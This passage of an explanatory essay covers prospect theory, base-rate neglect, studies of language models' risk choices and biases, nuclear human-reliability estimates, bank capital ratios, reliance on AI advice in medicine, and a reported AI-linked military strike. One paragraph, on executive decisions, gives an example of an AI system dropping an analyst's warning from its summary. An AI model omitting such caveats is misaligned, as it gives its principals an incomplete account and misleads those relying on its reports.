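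These estimates imply that the house owner with a 1% chance of losing 50,000 would pay up to about 1,280 for full insurance, compared with 691 under logarithmic utility. She would also value a 1% chance of winning 50,000 at about 1,860, although its average payout is only 500. The theory can therefore explain why one person buys both insurance and lottery tickets. But it applies to an owner who has read the odds, and one who knows the risk only from experience may well give a rare fire too little weight.

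Later research has lowered the estimate of loss aversion. A 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Brown and colleagues found a mean coefficient of 1.97 and a median of 1.69. If we ignore the rest of the theory, someone with a coefficient of 2.25 would turn down an even chance of winning 200 or losing 100, but someone with a coefficient of 1.97 or 1.69 would accept it. In experiments by Eldad Yechiam and colleagues, people showed no loss aversion when the stakes were small or the choice was repeated. An analyst who uses 2.25 for every decision will overstate how strongly many people avoid losses.

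### The cab problem and the choice of standard

Kahneman and Tversky also studied how people estimate probabilities they aren't given. In their best-known problem, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. In that city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and a court finds that he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. Participants estimate how likely it is that the cab was Blue.

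The most common answer among several hundred people was 80%, but the standard answer is 41%. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 Blue cabs Blue, but he would also call 17 of the 85 Green cabs Blue. Only 12 of the 29 cabs he calls Blue are therefore Blue, which is 41%. People who answer 80% have ignored the base rate, the share of all cabs that are Blue.

The same mistake can be expensive in a control room. If 1% of shifts have a gas leak, and a detector goes off in 90% of shifts with a leak and 10% of shifts without one, only 8.3% of shifts with an alarm have a leak. An operator who thinks the chance of a leak after an alarm is 90% will shut down the plant far too often, and one who has seen many false alarms may stop responding to them.

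Critics replied that the experimenters had chosen the wrong standard. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that the popular answer may be consistent with Bayes' rule, because Blue cabs may not have the same share of accidents as they do of the city's cabs. If each Blue cab has twice as many accidents as each Green one, the chance that the cab was Blue rises from 41% to 59%. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum added that the answer also depends on how witnesses behave. The court tested this witness on a sample in which half the cabs were Blue. On the street, where he expects most cabs to be Green, he might be less willing to call one Blue, which would make his report stronger evidence.

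Gigerenzer extended this criticism to research on biases in general, arguing that researchers treat every departure from one chosen norm as an error, even when the habit behind it works well in the environments people live in. Kahneman and Tversky replied that the dispute was largely about words.

Many people think that three heads followed by a tail (HHHT) is a more likely sequence than four heads (HHHH), though the two are equally likely in any given four tosses. But the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren noted in 2009 that people see limited runs of tosses and remember only part of them. In a run of 20 tosses, HHHT appears at least once 75% of the time and HHHH only 48% of the time, because occurrences of HHHH tend to cluster. The belief is therefore correct about which sequence a person is more likely to come across, but it becomes an error when she uses it to bet on the next toss.

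*Rethinking Rationality* (Pothos and Pleskac, 2022) distinguishes theories that judge people by their consistency with a set of rules from those that judge them by how well they reach their goals. It notes a lack of evidence that people's actual inconsistencies do them much harm. The money pump argument proves that an inconsistent person could lose money, but not that anyone is there to exploit the inconsistency. For risk analysis, it is more useful to judge people by how well they reach their goals. Base-rate neglect matters in the control room because it leads to needless shutdowns, regardless of how we judge people's answers to the cab problem.

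Gigerenzer's most practical objection is to how researchers present the figures. In 1995, he and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people problems like the cab problem either in percentages or in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases such as "12 of the 15 Blue cabs". The share of answers that followed Bayes' rule was 16% with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. Part of the improvement comes from easier arithmetic, since the counts already include the base rate. About half the answers were still wrong, so the format does not explain the whole error. Still, reprinting a plant's alarm manual in natural frequencies is far easier than retraining its operators in probability theory.

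### How this research differs from Simon's

Simon asked what procedure a limited agent could carry out for a given task, whereas Kahneman and Tversky started with the classical standard and recorded how people's answers departed from it. Prospect theory keeps the weighted sum of expected utility theory and makes it more complicated, so it cannot explain how people save effort. It also takes the list of options as given, so it applies only once an owner buying insurance has two policies in front of her. Simon's theory covers an owner who takes the first adequate policy or has never heard of partial cover.

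The two approaches can be combined, since the reference point in prospect theory may be an aspiration level. For example, a manager who has promised a profit of 5 million would treat a profit of 4 million as a loss. Since people tend to take risks to avoid a loss, she may gamble to reach her target, although a manager with the same prospects who had promised 3 million would avoid the gamble.

### Which theory best predicts people's choices

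Small sets of carefully chosen gambles can show that a theory is wrong, but not how well it predicts choices in general. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues compared theories using nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles that people had chosen between online. They trained neural networks to find the best version of each kind of theory. One network could use any utility function but had to weight outcomes by their stated probabilities, as in expected utility theory. Another could also distort the probabilities, as in prospect theory. The least restricted network could evaluate each gamble differently depending on the other gamble in the pair.

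Prospect theory predicted people's choices better than expected utility did, and the networks that compared the two gambles directly did better still. The researchers then found a simpler model that came close to the best network. It mixes two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities, in proportions that depend on the pair of gambles. Prospect theory with a single set of parameters therefore misses a systematic pattern in how people choose.

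Others have questioned how far this model applies outside the original data. Tobias Thomas and colleagues reported in 2024 that the online participants chose almost at random in some cases where one option was plainly better, which suggests carelessness. Models trained on those choices did not transfer well to laboratory choices. Ori Plonsky and colleagues had more success in 2025 with BEAST-GB, which combines machine learning with a psychological theory. The theory assumes that people compare average pay-offs but also imagine a few outcomes from each option and favour the option that does better in that sample. BEAST-GB predicted choices more accurately than neural networks trained on large amounts of data, and it transferred well to new experiments. This result favours bounded rationality, because including a limited decision procedure in the model improved its predictions.

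Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in 2025, relies less on theory. They built it by training an existing language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of new participants better than the specialised psychological models did. Critics objected that good predictions do not show that Centaur reaches its answers in the way people do. This may not matter to an insurer who only wants to know how many customers will buy a policy, but it matters if she plans to change the policy in a way that no experiment has covered, because the predictions then depend on whether the model has captured the causes of people's choices.

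### How language models choose between gambles

Language models learn from human writing, so one might expect them to make the same errors as people. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States on three pairs of gambles.

| Pair | Option A | Average | Option B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 (33%) | 33.00 | 96 (34%) | 32.64 |
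| 2 | 5,000 (80%) | 4,000 | 3,500 for certain | 3,500 |
| 3 | 7 (10%) | 0.70 | 4 (20%) | 0.80 |

Each pair of gambles appeared as gains and as losses, in both orders, and with three kinds of instruction about explaining the answer. The options came either with stated odds or as a list of 20 or 100 past pay-offs. The researchers put the resulting 324 questions to each model ten times, then calculated how closely the choices matched those of an agent that always maximises average pay-off.

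The leading models formed two groups. The choices of the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated with the maximiser's at between 0.86 and 1. The correlations were below 0.5 for conversational models, which were not trained to reason or were used without reasoning, and 0.14 for people. No leading model's choices closely resembled people's, and the highest correlation between the two was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

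Ge and colleagues deliberately used gambles similar to those in which Kahneman and Tversky had found departures from the theory, so the figure of 0.14 does not mean that people choose almost at random in general. Maximising average pay-off is also a stricter standard than maximising expected utility. Someone with savings of 1,000 and logarithmic utility maximises her expected utility by taking the certain 3,500 in the second pair, but her choice would count as an error in this comparison.

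Conversational models often changed their choice when the researchers swapped the order of the options or described gains as losses. People did this much less often, and reasoning models hardly ever did. A risk analyst who replaced survey participants with a conversational model would therefore introduce more of these errors.

When given past pay-offs instead of odds, all the leading models chose less like the maximiser and more like people. The change was modest for the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. People, by contrast, chose more like the maximiser. Some difference between the formats is reasonable, because a list of 20 pay-offs from each option in the first pair favours the option with the lower true average nearly half the time. Many models came closer to the maximiser when the list had 100 pay-offs.

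Ge and colleagues found a clue to the cause in smaller models that anyone can download. They compared versions of the same model with and without training in mathematical reasoning, and the versions with it were consistently closer to the maximiser. Most conversational models also came closer to the maximiser when they had to add one sentence of explanation, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid part of the gain.

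Ge and colleagues also fitted two versions of prospect theory to the choices. In one, people's risk attitudes and probability weights are similar to the language models', but people choose almost at random between losses. In the other, people are extremely risk-averse and distort probabilities heavily. The two versions fit about equally well, and three pairs of gambles are too few to tell which is right. Fitted parameters like these are therefore not reliable evidence of how people or language models evaluate risk.

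### Human answers without human processes

A language model can give a human-like answer for a reason that no person would have. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with the St. Petersburg game in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, and it doubles with each additional toss. Each possible toss adds $1 to the average prize (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, and so on), so the average is infinite, yet people will pay only a few dollars to play.

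The researchers asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the game. At the more random of two settings, 26 named a finite sum, and the median was $10. This looks like human caution. The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces the average prize to $21, including $1 from the case in which every toss lands tails. With this limit, 26 of the 28 models offered exactly $21.

The two answers are inconsistent under any sensible theory of choice. The shortened game never pays more than the full one and sometimes pays less, so nobody who values the full game at $10 should pay $21 for the shortened one. The models probably calculated when the answer was finite and otherwise gave an amount that sounded reasonable, though the experiment cannot confirm this. Telling them to imagine being human left 65% of their response patterns in the modified games unchanged. Huang and colleagues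 switched off extended reasoning in most of the models. They also did not put the same questions to people, but the inconsistency does not depend on a human comparison.

Models can still have stable attitudes to risk. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone through wind, judging how urgently patients needed care, and investing money. Participants also rated the danger in each task from 0 to 100, so the researchers could compare the ratings with the participants' choices. This comparison distinguishes a model that misjudges a danger, which needs better information, from one that recognizes the danger and accepts it, which needs different instructions.

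Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. The models also covered a much narrower range than the people did, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because a sample of six usually covers a narrower range than a sample of a hundred. If the range stays narrow with more models, firms that delegate decisions to them may all take the same risks at the same time.

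A model's stable attitude to risk does not determine how it reacts when the stakes rise. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play poker. GPT-5.4 chose to bet in about 45% of hands, while the three most cautious models did so in 18% to 23%. The researchers then increased one of the compulsory bets from 10 chips to 200, while each player still started with 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered far fewer hands and raised less often, GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. Ranking the models by their boldness at low stakes would not have predicted these reactions.

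### Biases under longer reasoning

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* tested seven models on 30 business scenarios and found that longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. Each scenario had a neutral version and a version designed to trigger a bias, for example by adding an irrelevant number or describing the scenario in terms of losses. The bias score is the change in the average answer between the two versions, as a share of the answer scale. It is positive when the answer shifts in the direction typical of people.

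| Bias | What it means in people | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimates stay close to an irrelevant number | +0.16 |
| Availability | Events that come easily to mind seem more common | −0.04 |
| Escalation of commitment | Past spending keeps a failing project alive | −0.07 |
| Confirmation bias | Evidence for an existing belief counts for more | −0.14 |
| Framing | Describing the same outcomes as gains or losses changes the choice | −0.34 |
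| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than equal gains | −0.59 |

Anchoring was the only bias that went in the same direction in the models as in people. Framing, escalation, confirmation bias and loss aversion went in the opposite direction in all seven models, but with five scenarios for each bias, only the framing result was statistically reliable. The reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning.

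The experiment covers only short reasoning. The researcher requested budgets of up to 8,192 tokens, but GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 on average at every setting, and Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 620 at most. Also, not every negative score is an error. The study suggests that models reverse loss aversion because they choose the option with the higher expected value. If so, the reversal is correct under rational choice theory for someone who is neutral towards risk, and a score of zero would be worse.

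These results seem to conflict with those of Ge and colleagues, whose reasoning models were almost unaffected by framing. The difference is probably due to the tasks. A model can calculate which of two gambles has the higher average payoff, and more reasoning helps it do so. Few business scenarios have a correct answer that it can calculate, so longer reasoning gives it nothing to check its first impression against.

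### What removes a bias

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) provides evidence for this explanation. When problems like the one about the gas detector listed their figures clearly, all six models and settings in the main experiment came close to the standard answer, and base-rate neglect almost disappeared.

The error returned in smaller models when the figures were part of a story. Qwen3-8B, answering on a scale from 0 to 100, repeated one of the story's percentages in 44% of cases, as people do when they answer 80% to the cab problem. gpt-oss-120b, which could reason before answering, made almost no errors on the same stories.

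Jhang then tried several remedies on four models. One was to ask for five estimates, with or without a weight for each, because averaging multiple estimates from a person can improve accuracy. Another was to ask for the arithmetic. The table gives the average error in percentage points on base-rate problems and on problems that describe the same facts as either successes or failures.

| What the model had to give | Base-rate error | Framing error |
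|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Arithmetic, then an estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Five estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Arithmetic nearly eliminated both the framing error and the base-rate error. Asking for five estimates almost eliminated the framing error but made the base-rate error worse, and asking for weights as well made both worse again. The request for weights changed the estimates themselves, since averaging them with equal weights instead of the models' own changed the base-rate error by only 0.05 points.

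When Jhang replaced the scale from 0 to 100 with one from 0 to 13, the share of the models' answers that repeated a number from the problem fell from 31% to under 1%, but the average error rose by 6.8 points. Someone who checked only for copied numbers would have wrongly concluded that the models had improved.

### Human biases as a checklist for AI

Known human biases suggest useful tests for language models but are poor predictors of the results. Anchoring, for example, varies greatly in strength. In Jhang's main experiment, the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 barely moved towards a number presented as random, while those of Qwen3-8B moved almost all the way. Many of those questions had factual answers that a strong model may already have learned, whereas the business scenarios did not.

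Other human biases may be reversed in models. People who know an outcome usually overstate how likely it seemed beforehand. When Jhang told models the outcome and asked them to judge its probability from the original situation alone, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower probabilities, on average, than they had without knowing the outcome. An auditor who looks only for the human error would miss the opposite one. She should measure errors in both directions and, where there is no correct answer, check whether irrelevant changes alter the model's choice.

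The list of human biases also gives too little attention to some of the largest errors. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that three older models picked the first option in opinion questions 77% to 79% of the time, when chance would give about 37%. A model that advises on insurance could have this fault and still pass every test for loss aversion. A standard list of biases would also leave out the St. Petersburg contradiction, in which models offered more for a worse game. An auditor can find such errors by reversing the order of the options, changing the format of the odds, or making one option plainly worse and checking whether the model still values it as highly.

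Prompts that warned the same three models against bias greatly reduced their preference for options in a particular position, but lowered their accuracy on judgment problems such as anchoring by 4.4 percentage points. An operator who added such a warning to reduce the effect of option order on a model's recommendations could make its risk estimates worse, so each remedy needs its own test.

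## Risk assessments that assume rational or bounded decision-makers

Insurers, nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and hospitals have to make assumptions about how people choose. Their records can show how large an error a wrong assumption causes.

### Who buys flood insurance

The US government provides most of the country's household flood insurance through its National Flood Insurance Program. In 2022 the economist Katherine Wagner reported that premiums in high-risk zones averaged two-thirds of the owners' expected costs. At that rate, an owner with a 1% yearly chance of losing $50,000 would pay about $333 a year for insurance that pays out an average of $500 a year.

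Under rational choice theory, any owner who knows these odds and does not enjoy risk should buy flood insurance. Wagner found that fewer than 60% did, although the law requires many owners with mortgages to have it. Suppose a town has 10,000 such houses. An analyst who assumes rational, well-informed owners will predict almost no uninsured losses. If 60% of the owners were insured, a flood that reached every house would leave the other 4,000 with total losses of 200 million.

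In 1978 Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues published interviews with about 3,000 households in areas prone to floods or earthquakes, a field study that Herbert Simon cited in his Nobel lecture. Many people without insurance could not say what it cost or how likely a disaster was. People who had been through a disaster or knew someone with a policy were much more likely to be insured. Kunreuther concluded that people often ignore a hazard if they think its probability is below some threshold.

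The threshold works like an aspiration level for safety. An owner whose threshold is 2% a year treats a 1% risk as zero, so she never looks up the premium, and cutting it from 333 to 100 has no effect on her. She may start to think about insurance if a leaflet presents the same risk as a 22% chance of at least one flood in 25 years. An owner who maximises expected utility would respond to the lower premium but not to the new wording.

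The two theories also predict different behavior after a flood. Justin Gallagher reported in 2014 that the number of flood insurance policies in American communities rose about 9% in the year after a flood, then returned to its old level over roughly a decade. One flood is weak evidence about the long-run risk. A household that estimates its yearly risk from the past 100 years, which included one flood, should raise its estimate from 1% to about 2% after another. A household that uses only the past ten years would raise its estimate from zero to 10%, then return to zero once the flood was more than ten years old. The rise and decline that Gallagher found fit the second household better.

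Many owners soon drop their flood insurance. In 2012 Erwann Michel-Kerjan, Sabine Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther examined the programme's policies from 2001 to 2009. On average, 74% of new policies were still in force after one year and only 36% after five. House moves explained only part of this, because Americans typically stayed in a home longer than they kept a policy. If the chance of a flood is 1% a year, 95% of owners will see no flood in five years, and Kunreuther thinks many of them regard the premiums as a bad investment.

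A defender of rational choice can argue that an owner may also go without insurance because she is short of cash or expects government help after a disaster. Few of the uninsured households in the 1978 study expected such help, however. In 2018 Carolyn Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky found that disaster grants reduced the amount of cover people bought but not the number of people who bought it.

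Experiments only partly support the threshold. In 1993 Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey had people bid for insurance against unlikely losses. Some bid nothing, as a threshold would predict, while others bid far more than the average loss. In 2009 Susan Laury, Melayne McInnes and Todd Swarthout kept the average loss constant and found that people insured more often against rare large losses than against common small ones, contrary to the threshold. Their participants were shown the odds, whereas a householder may never look them up. An insurer forecasting sales should therefore estimate separately how many owners will consider a policy and how many of those will accept its price.

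### Estimating operators' errors with SPAR-H

Nuclear regulators use human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people will fail at a given task. They do not assume that plant operators always choose rationally, although that assumption looks safer in a control room than in a household because operators train for rare events and have written procedures for them. If operators always worked out what their instruments implied and took the best action, an analyst could count only failures of the equipment and instruments.

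One such method is SPAR-H, which David Gertman, Harold Blackman and colleagues set out for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in a manual of 2005, NUREG/CR-6883. It divides a task into diagnosis, which means working out what is happening and what to do, and action, which means carrying out the response. The basic error probability is 1% for diagnosis and 0.1% for action. The analyst multiplies each by factors for eight conditions:

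P(error) = basic probability × factor₁ × factor₂ × … × factor₈

The table gives the factors for three of the conditions, for diagnosis tasks while the reactor is running. The other conditions are training, procedures, display quality, fitness for duty, and how well the crew and plant organise their work.

| Condition | Better than normal | Normal | Worse than normal | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
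| Available time | 0.1 or 0.01 | 1 | 10 (barely adequate) | Certain failure |
| Stress | None | 1 | 2 (high) | 5 (extreme) |
| Complexity | 0.1 (obvious) | 1 | 2 (moderate) | 5 (high) |

Suppose operators must diagnose a leak in barely adequate time, under high stress, when the signs are moderately complex. Everything else is normal. Multiplying gives

0.01 × 10 × 2 × 2 = 0.40

When three or more conditions are worse than normal, the manual requires a correction, because simple multiplication can produce impossible results. With barely adequate time and the worst stress and complexity, for example, the product would be 2.5. If N is the basic probability and C the product of the factors, the corrected value is

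P(error) = N × C / (N × (C − 1) + 1)

For the leak, this is 0.40 / 1.39, or 29%. If high stress is the only problem in carrying out the response, the action part adds 0.001 × 2, or 0.2%, and the total remains about 29%.

An earlier alarm that gave the operators a normal amount of time would reduce the total to about 4%. An analyst who assumed the operators were rational would see no benefit in the earlier alarm if they already had just enough time to respond, but SPAR-H gives her a reason to pay for it. SPAR-H only adjusts the error probability for conditions that make it harder to search for an explanation. Unlike Simon's theory, it does not describe how operators search or when they settle on an explanation.

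The adjustment also assumes that high stress doubles the error rate whether the crew has two minutes or an hour to act. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* points out that the manual does not clearly explain where the multipliers come from.

### How well the estimates match real crews

The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) compared such estimates with what crews did in a simulator in Halden, Norway. Fourteen crews of licensed operators faced simulated accidents. Without knowing the results, 13 teams of analysts, most using different methods, predicted how likely the crews were to fail at each task.

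In one accident scenario, a steam generator tube broke, and crews had to find the damaged generator and isolate it. All 14 crews did this in the ordinary version. In a harder version, the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak were missing, and seven of the 14 crews failed. The other seven succeeded, so the missing readings alone do not explain the failures.

One team of analysts had estimated a 2% chance of failure in the harder version. Another had estimated 2.5% for a task that every crew failed. Both teams had assumed that a crew following the right emergency procedure would have little left to diagnose, but the crews had to keep interpreting the plant's condition as they worked through the steps. In an accident in which the generators lost their water supply, some crews were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring it that they did not notice the water-level readings were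 wrong.

Analysts using SPAR-H also left out diagnosis for some tasks, which in effect assumes that operators understand everything they see, even though the method was designed for fallible operators. In the leak example, leaving it out would reduce the estimate from 29% to 0.2%.

Some predictions were too pessimistic. Analysts commonly assumed that a crew that had failed at one step was more likely to fail at the next. But the crews that were late to start emergency cooling after the loss of water all did so before the reactor core was damaged. By then they had more time and clearer signs, and they no longer had to deal with the broken pumps. No method gave estimates that were consistently too high or too low, so a regulator could not ensure a cautious estimate by choosing a particular method.

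*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016), a later American test, found better results. Nine teams of analysts visited the plant and interviewed its trainers before making their predictions. Their estimates mostly ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty. Two teams using SPAR-H agreed less closely than two using an older method called ASEP. Even teams that produced similar numbers sometimes gave quite different reasons for them, which matters to a plant manager deciding what to fix.

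Only four crews took part in the American test, and neither study had enough crews to check very small probabilities. If all 14 crews succeed at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19% (at 95% confidence), and if all four succeed, it could be as high as 53%. The evidence supports using SPAR-H to find the tasks that deserve more time or better displays, but it gives much less support to a claim that a particular error has a 0.2% probability.

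### Risk weights and a simple ratio for banks

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose money. Regulators can use two ratios to measure whether a bank has enough. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio is calculated the same way, except that each asset is first multiplied by a weight for how risky it is.

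The Basel Accord of 1988, the first international agreement on bank capital, set risk weights of zero for the government bonds of rich countries, 50% for home mortgages and 100% for business loans. The table applies these weights to two invented banks.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 60 billion in mortgages, 40 billion in government bonds | 100 billion in business loans |
| Capital | 4 billion | 6 billion |
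| Leverage ratio | 4% | 6% |
| Risk-weighted assets | 30 billion | 100 billion |
| Risk-weighted ratio | 13.3% | 6% |

Bank A looks much safer on the risk-weighted ratio and less safe on the leverage ratio. If the weights are right, the risk-weighted ratio is the better guide. But if mortgages prove riskier than expected and lose 7% of their value, Bank A loses 4.2 billion and has no capital left.

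A regulator who follows rational choice theory would estimate the risk of every asset and weight it accordingly. Later versions of the Basel rules moved in this direction by letting banks estimate risks with their own models. Haldane and Madouros, two Bank of England officials, calculated in their 2012 speech *The dog and the frisbee* that a large bank might need to estimate several million numbers. Its model of loan losses might rest on 20 to 30 years of data, which barely covers one crisis. A regulator who assumes bounded rationality would expect so many estimates from so little data to contain large errors, for the same reason that simple rules can beat regression on new cases.

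Haldane and Madouros tested the two ratios on about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis that followed, 37 of them failed or needed government help. These banks had started with leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower, on average, than the others, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Risk-weighted ratios did not differ reliably between the two groups. The best measure was a bank's stock market value, rather than its accounting capital, divided by its total assets. It explained about ten times as much of the pattern of failure as the main risk-weighted ratio did.

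Among about 8,500 small American banks, by contrast, of which 442 failed, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not reliably do so. Haldane and Madouros suggest that the risks of small banks may be easier to estimate. Another possibility is that these banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets.

But even for small banks, more indicators did not always help. Haldane and Madouros built a model from several measures of a bank's capital, loans, management, earnings and cash reserves. When they fitted it to 100 banks and tested it on others, it did worse than assuming that every bank had the same chance of failing. A random sample of 100 of these banks contains only about five failures, too few to show how much each measure matters. With 1,000 banks, the full model did better than assuming equal chances,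 but worse than a model that used only cash reserves and similar assets.

Aikman and colleagues (2021), in *Taking Uncertainty Seriously*, reached similar conclusions. They found that leverage and the ratio of loans to deposits often predicted the failure of large banks better than more complex measures did. Simple decision trees, which ask a few yes-or-no questions in order, performed about as well as regression. The two studies are not fully independent, because Haldane and Madouros had drawn on early results from two of Aikman's coauthors, Gerd Gigerenzer and Sujit Kapadia.

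### How banks respond to the rule

A ratio that predicts bank failure may predict it less well once regulators require banks to meet it. If regulators required only a leverage ratio of at least 3%, Bank A could sell its 40 billion in government bonds and make business loans instead. Its leverage ratio would stay at 4%, but its possible losses would be far larger. Under the 1988 risk weights, the same change would raise its risk-weighted assets from 30 to 70 billion. Its required capital, at 8% of those assets, would rise from 2.4 to 5.6 billion, which is 1.6 billion more than it has.

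The main objection to the simple rule is that bankers will look for profitable ways around whatever the regulator measures. This objection relies on a rational choice model of the bank. The regulator can safely assume that bankers will behave this way, even though she may not know which assets are dangerous. Complicated rules do not stop them either. Haldane and Madouros argue that detailed risk weights leave almost unlimited room for avoidance, because a bank that estimates its own risks has a reason to estimate them low.

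Michael Grill, Jan Hannes Lang and Jonathan Acosta-Smith studied European banks after regulators announced a leverage rule. Banks close to the limit took somewhat more risk, as the objection predicts. But they also raised more capital, and the researchers concluded that the extra capital more than made up for the extra risk.

After 2008, regulators brought back the leverage ratio and also revised and raised the risk-weighted requirements, according to *Epilogue*, a chapter on the history of bank capital. A bank that buys riskier assets to exploit the leverage ratio needs more capital under the risk weights. One that finds assets with misleadingly low weights still has to meet the leverage ratio. Using both measures protects against some errors in the regulators' estimates and some attempts by banks to exploit them, but a bank can still look for assets for which both measures require too little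 capital.

### Attention as the scarce resource

Banks produce far more figures than a supervisor can read. Simon described the general problem in 1971: "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". An organisation that produces more information therefore also needs a better way to decide what people should look at.

AI makes this problem worse because it produces analysis so quickly. Suppose a supervisor receives 400 recommendations from an AI system in an eight-hour shift and needs six minutes to check each one properly, so she can check 80. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, there are eight errors, and checking at random will find fewer than two of them on average. If a faster system makes 4,000 recommendations per shift with the same accuracy, there will be 80 errors, and she will still find fewer than two on average.

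She would do much better if she knew which recommendations were most doubtful. If six of the original eight errors were among the 80 most doubtful, she could find all six in the same time. Hill (2026) argues in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* that deciding what deserves attention becomes more important as analysis becomes easier to obtain. Foster (2026) also treats the allocation of human attention as the central problem in overseeing AI agents in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*. Both papers are theoretical and do not measure supervisors' performance.

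Hill adds that careful work at every stage can still end in a bad decision. For example, an analyst may warn that a forecast depends on old data, but an AI system may leave the warning out of its summary, and the executive who approves the plan may never learn of it. Hill calls this "qualification attrition". Giving the executive more time would not help unless someone also preserved the warning.

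### Relying on an AI that is wrong

Free information cannot leave a rational decision-maker worse off on average, so a rational doctor with an AI adviser should do at least as well as she would alone. But a doctor with limited attention may save effort by accepting the advice and examining the case less closely.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The table shows how often they were right when the suggestion was right and when it was wrong.

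| Radiologist's experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Great | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison is slightly unfair because the cases with wrong suggestions may have been harder even without a suggestion.

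Some of this reliance was reasonable. The system's suggestions were right in all of the first ten cases, so a radiologist who began with no view of its accuracy should then have expected it to be right about 92% of the time. If she is right 80% of the time herself, and one of the two must be right when they disagree, she should have backed the system with 73% confidence. But in the next 40 cases the suggestions were right only 70% of the time, so she should have backed herself with 63% confidence. She could not easily have known that the system had become less reliable, because she had to catch its mistakes herself to find out.

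Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases, with advice from a language model, to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course in using AI. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% for their diagnoses, while the others scored 85%.

The researchers in these experiments deliberately gave people bad advice, so the results show how people respond to errors but not whether AI helps them overall. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments to examine that question. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. An analyst who assumes that a human check always makes an AI system safer will sometimes underestimate the risk.

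### The Swedish mammography trial

A well-designed system can use AI to direct attention. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In a trial of about 106,000 women, researchers randomly assigned half to a procedure in which an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. In 2023, Kristina Lång and colleagues published interim results in which this procedure reduced the number of readings by 44%.

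Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of all cancers that radiologists found at screening or that came to light before the next screening, compared with 73.8% without AI. It did not cause more false alarms.

A higher detection rate can be misleading, because some of the extra cancers may grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The number of cancers that appear between screenings is a better test of whether the radiologists missed dangerous ones. That number was 12% lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial therefore gives good evidence that radiologists could read far fewer images without missing more cancers, but weaker evidence that they missed fewer dangerous ones.

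The trial is consistent with Dratsch's experiment. A radiologist still examined every mammogram, the AI system was good at the task, and the clinic used its scores to identify where a second opinion was most useful. The trial measured the performance of this whole arrangement, including any mistakes the radiologists made by trusting the AI too much.

### The strike on a school in Minab

Nobody has comparable evidence about AI in military targeting. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, a strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, helped the American military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one target every 86 seconds, although many people could work on different targets at once.

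Press reports citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so the cause remains unsettled.

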